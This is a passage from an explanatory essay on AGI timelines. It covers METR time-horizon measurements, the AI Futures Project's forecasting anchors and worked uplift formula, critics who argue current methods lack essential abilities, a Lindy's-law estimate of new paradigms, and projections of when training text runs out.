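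Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same company's data to argue against the forecasts, saying that horizons on real work are far below what METR's chart suggests and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. The first point is right, but a lower starting level delays an exponential trend by only a few doublings. Slower growth at 80% reliability would matter more, because it could mean that agents are learning to do harder tasks occasionally but not reliably. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether this is happening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also reports weak performance on real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard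 it expects of an employee.

AI models remain weak at work that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are large parts of research, so a long time horizon on automatically scored tasks could overstate how close AI is to doing research on its own.

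The measurements are less precise than a smooth chart suggests. In January 2026, only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks had human timings, and the rest relied on estimates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's January changes to its measurements, mostly to the tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The suite also covers only a few fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to others, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

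Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI was about to replace a large share of office workers. METR doesn't claim that, and it says in its guidance that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most detailed public model that turns such measurements into dates. Its main milestone is Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The model projects effective compute forward until it reaches the amount this milestone requires. Nobody can observe that amount in advance, so the forecasters infer it from a measurable quantity they call an anchor.

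Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead at first based their forecast only on the time horizon. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described two "huge weaknesses" of that approach. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It is also disputed whether the horizon's growth will itself accelerate, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. So they added two more anchors and now take a weighted mixture of all three.

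The forecasters trust the coding uplift anchor most. It is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder milestone. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on things other than ability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

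All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every anchor and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

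### The uplift forecast, worked through

The project also offers a simple version of the uplift forecast that anyone can do by hand. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1, which the forecasters assume grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at Automated Coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

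Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20× at Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which at 5 months each is about 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
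|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2× | 10 months | 20× | 42 | February 2030 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

The final threshold makes little difference. Raising it from 20× to 32×, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it. Today's uplift also matters a great deal when it is close to 1, because an uplift of 2× exceeds 1 by five times as much as an uplift of 1.2× does.

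These are also the two inputs with the weakest evidence. A METR study found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at 4×, which the forecasters suspect is too high. Kokotajlo's 2× is a judgement between the two.

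The 5-month doubling time has a similar history. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which would mean doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters adjusted the result to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

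The full model also allows for AI speeding up AI research and for changes in the growth of compute. The forecasters treat data less carefully, assuming that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would push the dates back a bit. The forecasters also expect that they have made mistakes they don't know about. Until recently, for instance, the model left out the time it takes to train a new system after somebody finds a better algorithm. For all the dates, the forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be too early if governments or companies chose to slow down.

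### The dates since August

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Their August forecasts gave slightly earlier dates. METR then investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

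On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, so it needs skills beyond coding. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

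This is a large change to make in under three months, mostly because of one report that outsiders can only partly check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he says the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

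### Where judgement still enters

Anyone who extrapolates a measured trend assumes that the problems ahead are no harder, relative to the effort going into them, than those researchers solved during the period measured.

Forecasters also have to decide where on the trend the milestone lies. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every four months, and at that rate the change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He and Lifland used the same model and public data, but their medians were still two years apart. They also had to choose how much weight to give each anchor and how soon revenue growth would slow, and each then adjusted the model's output to make a personal forecast.

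The step from coding to AGI requires the most judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, the project expects an Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. That interval depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste, a sense of which ideas and experiments are worth trying. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff, who had to judge the models' ideas themselves, found none they could use.

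## The case that something essential is missing

Some critics think AGI needs an ability that current training methods don't produce, so benchmark scores could keep rising for years without bringing AGI much closer. They disagree about what is missing, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong. Ilya Sutskever thinks models need too many examples and transfer too little of what they learn to new situations. Andrej Karpathy has stressed that models stop learning when training ends, and Yann LeCun has argued that they have no model of the physical world. Gary Marcus and others doubt that current models can form new abstractions or invent new explanations.

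### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now time for research again, "just with big computers". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

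Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize much worse than people do. They score well on hard tests and then fail in ways that a person with the same scores would not. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that developers often choose reinforcement learning tasks inspired by the tests on which they want a good score.

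Reinforcement learning is also wasteful. A model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score, which training then applies to every step. Karpathy, talking to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*, gave the example of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training reinforces everything in those three, including the mistakes, whereas a person would work out afterwards which parts had helped.

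Sutskever expects developers to reduce the waste with value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't need to finish the game to know that the last move was bad. But he says a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he does not think value functions are the missing piece. He believes there is a deeper principle behind human learning and has ideas about what it is, but he would not describe them because of commercial secrecy. Outsiders therefore can't check it, just as they couldn't check the obstacles that readers kept to themselves in 2023.

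One possible explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they could already recognise cars at five. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little practice, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He concludes that people have a better method of learning, and that AI could have one too.

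An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), estimates that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's program AlphaStar. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The estimate generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is about 23 years of practice.

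Comparing AlphaStar's practice with a professional player's is not a fair test of a modern language model. AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while a professional player also has years of other experience. Like the player, a language model draws on earlier learning when it takes on a new task, which is how GPT-3 could learn from a few examples. A fairer comparison would measure how much practice a pretrained model and an educated adult each need to learn something new to both.

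Poor sample efficiency also raises the cost of training more than it limits what models can learn when practice is easy to generate. Developers can generate millions of attempts at mathematics and coding problems, for example. The essay is more persuasive about work that leaves few records, such as psychotherapy, closed-door negotiations, or the use of an obscure factory tool. If a model needs thousands of times more examples than a trainee, there may never be enough examples of such work to train it.

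Sutskever's claim would look wrong if a model learned an unfamiliar job to a professional standard with about as much practice as a person needs, and without developers building training tasks for it. The claim would also look doubtful if heavy training in mathematics and code made models much better at unrelated work.

He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years, or until about 2030 to 2045, so even he thinks the missing principle could be found by the early 2030s. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for it, which gives him a stake in the view that existing methods will stall. The system he forecasts is like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, whereas most companies define AGI as a system that can already do almost every job.

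### Keeping what it learns

Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI development at Tesla. In October 2025 he said it would take about a decade to make AI agents that a company would choose over an employee or intern. He listed several faults in current agents, including that people can't tell them something and expect them to remember it.

A language model holds information in its parameters, which are set during training, and in its context window, which contains the text of the current session. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context window to working memory. Patel illustrated the difference with Meta's Llama 3. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. While it processes a prompt, it holds about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly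 35 million times as much.

But the detailed memory lasts only as long as the session, and the next session starts from the same parameters. Karpathy suggests that people also build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into lasting knowledge. Language models have no such stage. To add one, developers might have a model review its sessions, generate practice material from them and use that to train a small set of extra parameters for each user.

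The Effective Altruism Forum essay originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence" explains why this matters for work. AlphaStar's win rate in the top league eventually stopped rising. Some leading players guessed that this was because the league has only about 200 players in each region, so the same people kept playing the program and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could not learn from them. This is only an anecdote, but the essay argues that most jobs are similar, because customers, colleagues and competitors keep changing. Research changes more than most jobs, so a system with frozen skills could not take it over.

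Patel objected to Karpathy that a model might learn by itself to keep useful notes or update its own parameters if reinforcement learning covered many sessions instead of one. Gwern had also expected lasting learning to appear as models grew. Karpathy was doubtful because each session begins with an empty context window. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory that same month, which suggests that larger models had not yet acquired the ability on their own.

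AI systems may not need to make lasting changes to their parameters as they work, since scaffolding already lets an agent write notes to a file and reread them later. The claim that they lack an essential ability would no longer hold if a system worked in one office for several months and improved as much as a new employee does. Researchers would have supplied the missing ability if the system improved by updating its parameters, but if it only reread its notes, lasting changes to the parameters were never essential.

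The essay gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a far more confident forecast than Karpathy's. Besides slow learning and frozen skills, it cites the electricity needed to scale up reinforcement learning, the lack of a good way to learn from video, the shortage of data for many skills, and weak generalization. As evidence of weak generalization, it says that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that even a millionfold increase in scale might not change this. Less than a year later, AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

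The other reasons don't justify such a low number either. Multiplying the odds of several breakthroughs could produce it, but only if the breakthroughs are independent. If AGI needed five independent breakthroughs, each with a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance of getting all five would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. But a method that learned quickly from few examples would help with most of the writer's list at once. The writer also says nobody knows when researchers will solve learning from video. That uncertainty is a good reason to spread a forecast over many years, but it can't support near certainty about the next seven.

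### A model of the physical world

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and has since started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue a different design. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that he wants AI to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it.

Next-token prediction works because the list of possible tokens is fixed and fairly short, but there is no comparable list of possible next frames in a video. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, is also unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next pixels. An agent with such a model could try out several plans in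 simulation before acting. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

Supporters of this view often cite driving. Transformer's writer qualified for a licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driverless software has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. But unlike a language model, Waymo's software learns from physical experience. It still needs hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, which is better evidence for Sutskever's claim about slow learning than for LeCun's claim about world models.

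It is also unclear how much physical understanding AGI requires, if AGI means doing almost all *cognitive* tasks. An accountant or a programmer rarely has to predict how an object will fall. LeCun's supporters reply that a world model could also cover abstract causes and effects, such as what happens when a company enters a new market, and that agents are unreliable on long tasks because they lack such a model. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons is only partial evidence against this argument, because the effects of an action are unusually easy to check in software.

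A language model with no separately built world model would prove LeCun wrong if it could control an unfamiliar robot about as well as a person could by remote control, or manage a long project in the physical world and revise its plan when things went wrong. If these tasks turn out to require a world model, the delay in reaching AGI could still be short. Google DeepMind, which already builds leading language models, is also working on large models that simulate the world, having announced plans for them at the start of 2025.

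### Abstraction and invention

Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with something else, such as explicit rules and symbols. In CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* he called an Apple paper on the limits of AI reasoning "pretty devastating", but conceded a weakness in its argument.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that large networks don't reliably learn general concepts and rules that they can recombine, even from a great deal of text. People do learn such abstractions. Somebody who understands "twice" can apply it to a verb they learned a minute ago. In the paper's view, language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already written the abstractions down in a formal language. It proposes building similar structures for other fields, such as maps of how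 medical facts relate, and using them to train small specialist models.

This pattern is real, but there is another explanation for it. Besides having formal abstractions, mathematics and programming have checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by looking at fields that have formal abstractions but no easy way to check answers, or the reverse.

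François Chollet, another prominent sceptic, designed the ARC puzzles to test this kind of reasoning. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts ARC as a partial test but thinks scientific invention requires more.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are already good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap behind a new scientific theory.

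His case study is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The main known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein couldn't have deduced the new theory either, because he was still looking for its axioms. Instead he imagined a person in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the person releases seem to fall exactly as they would on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

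Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at the axioms of general relativity by drawing on his knowledge of what falling feels like. He believes a current model could plausibly have derived the equations from those axioms, which took Einstein until 1915. To supply the axioms, he proposes giving AI a simulated world in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable.

Very few physicists have ever invented a theory like general relativity, so a system could match skilled humans on almost all cognitive tasks and still fail Zahavy's test. Zahavy also infers what every possible inventor needs from how one man described his own thinking. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that physical experience may be enough for such a leap but doesn't seem necessary in every case.

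Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the claim. Their problems give a model part of a mathematical structure and ask it to fill in the rest. Extra constraints rule out the standard answer and leave one correct answer. In the simplest problem, the standard answer gives a hidden set a single element. The constraints allow at most three elements and require a rearrangement of the set that leaves one particular element in place, moves at least one other, and undoes itself when repeated. The set must therefore have exactly three elements, two of which swap places.

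Fourteen models gave 13,300 answers under such constraints and fell back on the standard answer only once. Three of them gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 with them. So models can abandon their usual answer when it doesn't fit. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, so their experiment doesn't test whether models can come up with these themselves, as Einstein had to.

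The use of AI in scientific research also provides some evidence. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions made by Co-Scientist, an AI system for generating hypotheses. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model can produce plausible hypotheses without reasoning its way to them, and that people still have to sort the good from the bad. For a forecast, whether a model can also do this sorting matters more than how it arrives at its hypotheses.

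The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, because Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of induction, deduction or abduction alone explains where new mathematics comes from. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it proposes the equivalence of gravity and acceleration without a hint. If it did, Zahavy's claim would be false. Marcus's claim would be harder to defend if ordinary neural networks, without added symbolic machinery, reasoned as well about law or medicine as they do about mathematics.

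### What researchers said, and who has moved

Many researchers share these doubts in some form. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers began work in summer 2024 on a report about the future of the field, and also surveyed the wider community. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the report in March 2025. van der Weij puts the survey sample at 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that more than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component, which is close to Marcus's position.

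The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling are common among researchers, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 from larger models combined with new ideas could also have answered "very unlikely", because the question covered only current approaches. The sample was mostly academic, and people at the leading companies see stronger models earlier, though they also have more reason to be optimistic. The survey also predates most of the progress in agents, and no newer survey of similar size seems to have repeated the question.

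Some prominent people have since changed their positions, in both directions. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, the networks they replaced in language processing. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, contrasts this with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus's title overstates the remark. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists and is worth looking for with AI's help, but he did not say that AGI depends on it. A month later his colleague Brockman said that the existing GPT models would lead to AGI. Still, Altman's emphasis has changed, even though he has strong commercial reasons to say that current methods are enough.

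Karpathy has changed his mind in the other direction, at least about coding agents. In October 2025 he had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot, and said agents were "not net useful" for it. For example, he had written his own routine for coordinating eight chips, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were bad at writing code nobody had written before. Since AI research consists largely of such code, this was one of his reasons for expecting AGI later than many others did.

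By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy was leaving about 80% of his coding to agents and thought they had crossed a threshold in December, The Decoder reports. In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still thought they needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. By October, he was writing that advanced AI could do in weeks what might once have taken top specialists years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

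So one of his reasons for a long timeline stopped applying after about two months. His point about memory is separate, and these posts don't imply that models now keep what they learn. But agents became far more useful without that ability, which suggests that lacking it held them back less than he had thought.

### How long a new paradigm might take

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI could still arrive soon even if the critics are right that it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

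The rule follows from one assumption. Let G be the number of years between the last paradigm and the next, and T the number of years that have passed so far. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap, the fraction T/G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next paradigm arrives within t years if G is no more than T + t, which means that T/G is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is:

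$$P = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years ago, so the chance of something equally important arriving within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago. On that count the chance reaches 25% after 5⅓ years, which he rounds to five. He concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should give the missing paradigm about a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

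The result depends heavily on the starting event. These are the chances for five of the landmarks on Alexander's own list:

| Last comparable advance | T in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
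| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

Choosing a row means deciding how big the missing idea is. If lasting memory needs only an advance about as big as test-time reasoning, it will probably come soon. LeCun's position fits the transformer row, since he would keep deep learning but not language models. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may be as large a change as deep learning was. Alexander would reject the last row, reasoning that the brain is a neural network and so AGI will very likely be one too.

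The rule also gives long waits as much weight as short ones. If T is 9, the next paradigm has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years, and if T is 16, it has the same chance of taking more than 48. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't push AGI into the distant future, but his rule doesn't make AGI likely by 2031 either.

The next big paradigm may also not be the one AGI needs. After 2013, much of the field, including OpenAI, spent several years training agents to play games by reinforcement learning. Karpathy, who was at OpenAI then, now calls this a misstep because agents first needed the knowledge that language models later supplied. If AGI needs two more paradigms, or if the next one is another misstep, the chances are lower than those in the table.

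Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because there are many more AI researchers than there used to be. If research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to, and T and t are measured in units of effort instead of years, the chance of a new paradigm within three years rises from 25% to 47%. But later ideas may be harder to find, and Alexander says that in most fields this roughly cancels the growth in researchers. He also says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If so, many of the additional researchers are not looking for new paradigms. Sutskever similarly says that scaling led everyone to do the same thing and left the field with more companies than ideas.

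An invention also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computers they needed now exist. Sutskever's history supports Alexander in one respect, which is that a first test needs few chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, equal to about two of today's. But Patel pointed out that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and a company with fifty promising ideas can't tell in advance which one will keep working as it is scaled up. Even a two-year delay would leave only three of the next five years for the invention itself, which cuts the chance in the transformer row from 36% to 25%.

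Alexander's last argument is that a new paradigm would probably continue from the point where language models stop. When scaling stalls, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already have, after which progress resumes at its old pace. Something similar happened in 2024, when reinforcement learning on reasoning replaced pretraining as the main source of improvement. But reinforcement learning was added to existing language models and could use everything they had already learned. LeCun's design would replace those models, so it may have to start from a lower level of capability.

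## Will the training data run out?

Any successor to today's language models would still need training data. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have already exhausted all human data, and Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims. In 2023 Amodei estimated about a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

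The worry that training data will run out comes from the Chinchilla rule, under which a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. At recent growth rates, training compute increases a hundredfold in about three years, so the text needed grows tenfold in that time, while the amount people write grows more slowly.

### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much public text people have written and when a single training run would use all of it.

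Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted this stock for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam or filler, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could keep only the best 10% to 40% without losing much performance. Models can also usefully train on good text several times, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Using middle values for both, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and multiplying that by four gives about 400 trillion. Their summary rounds the result to 300 trillion, with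 a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The training sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Combining that trend with a projection of compute gave an estimate that a training run would use the whole stock of available training data in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The same group had wrongly predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It had counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that about half of good training text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work better than curated text, and that repeating text during training does little harm. These two findings account for most of the thirtyfold increase in the estimate. The entrant in the 2022 essay contest was right that data looked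 scarce only because nobody had tried hard to economise on it. But the new estimate already includes both gains, so they can't postpone the date again.

### How much text a training run needs

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, and the rule sets N, the number of parameters, at D/20. The number of tokens that a run of C FLOP calls for is therefore:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion. By the same scaling, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of roughly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸ because their projection uses a stock closer to 400 trillion.

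Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and says that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, it takes two and a half years to go from Grok 4 to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the text would run out around the start of 2028. Ten times more text could support a training run with a hundred times more compute, but compute grows by that much in under three years. Going from the bottom of the interval (100 trillion tokens) to the top (1,000 trillion) therefore delays the date by only about three years.

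The ratio of tokens to parameters matters about as much. Companies often exceed the rule's 20 tokens to get a model that is cheaper to run, which Villalobos and colleagues call overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 70B had about 200 tokens per parameter. This table gives the largest run, in FLOP, that each stock could supply at three ratios:

| Stock of text | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter |
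|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the data would run out sooner, in 2027, at a ratio of 100, and in 2025 at a ratio of 2,000, which could maximise profit under some assumptions about demand. But reinforcement learning now uses most training compute and needs little human text. If pretraining gets only a third of the total compute, pretraining runs reach any given size about eight months later.

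### What recent models have used

Leading American companies no longer say how much text they train on, so the public record comes mainly from Meta and Chinese developers. In Epoch AI's list of models, training data grows from about 0.4 trillion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to an estimated 5 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023, 15 trillion for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. Disclosed counts have hardly changed since then. DeepSeek trained its V4 models, released in 2026, on just over 32 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, but OpenAI did not disclose that figure, and the list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day.

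Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year. If Llama 3's token count had grown at that rate, models would have used more than 100 trillion tokens by spring 2026. The disclosed counts are about a third of that. Developers may be finding that more web text isn't worth the trouble, or they may be spending their compute on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also has less compute than its American rivals, whose training sets could be much larger. No disclosed count is near 300 trillion tokens, yet the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024.

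### Getting more from the same text

Repetition is the simplest way to stretch a limited supply. According to Villalobos and colleagues, a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text could make up for losing as much as three-quarters of it, by training on the remaining quarter four times. Further repeats help less and less, and repetition can add at most the equivalent of a dataset 3 to 15 times larger. Since the estimate of 300 trillion already allows for up to five times, more repetition would add little.

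Developers could also train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate from the scaling law that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off, though the larger models would cost more to run.

Better data selection has helped more. In 2024 one research team trained a model that matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on a broad set of language tasks with 6.6 times less training compute, and credited the way it had built its dataset. In September 2026 researchers published a small experiment on how much of the field's progress has come from such improvements.

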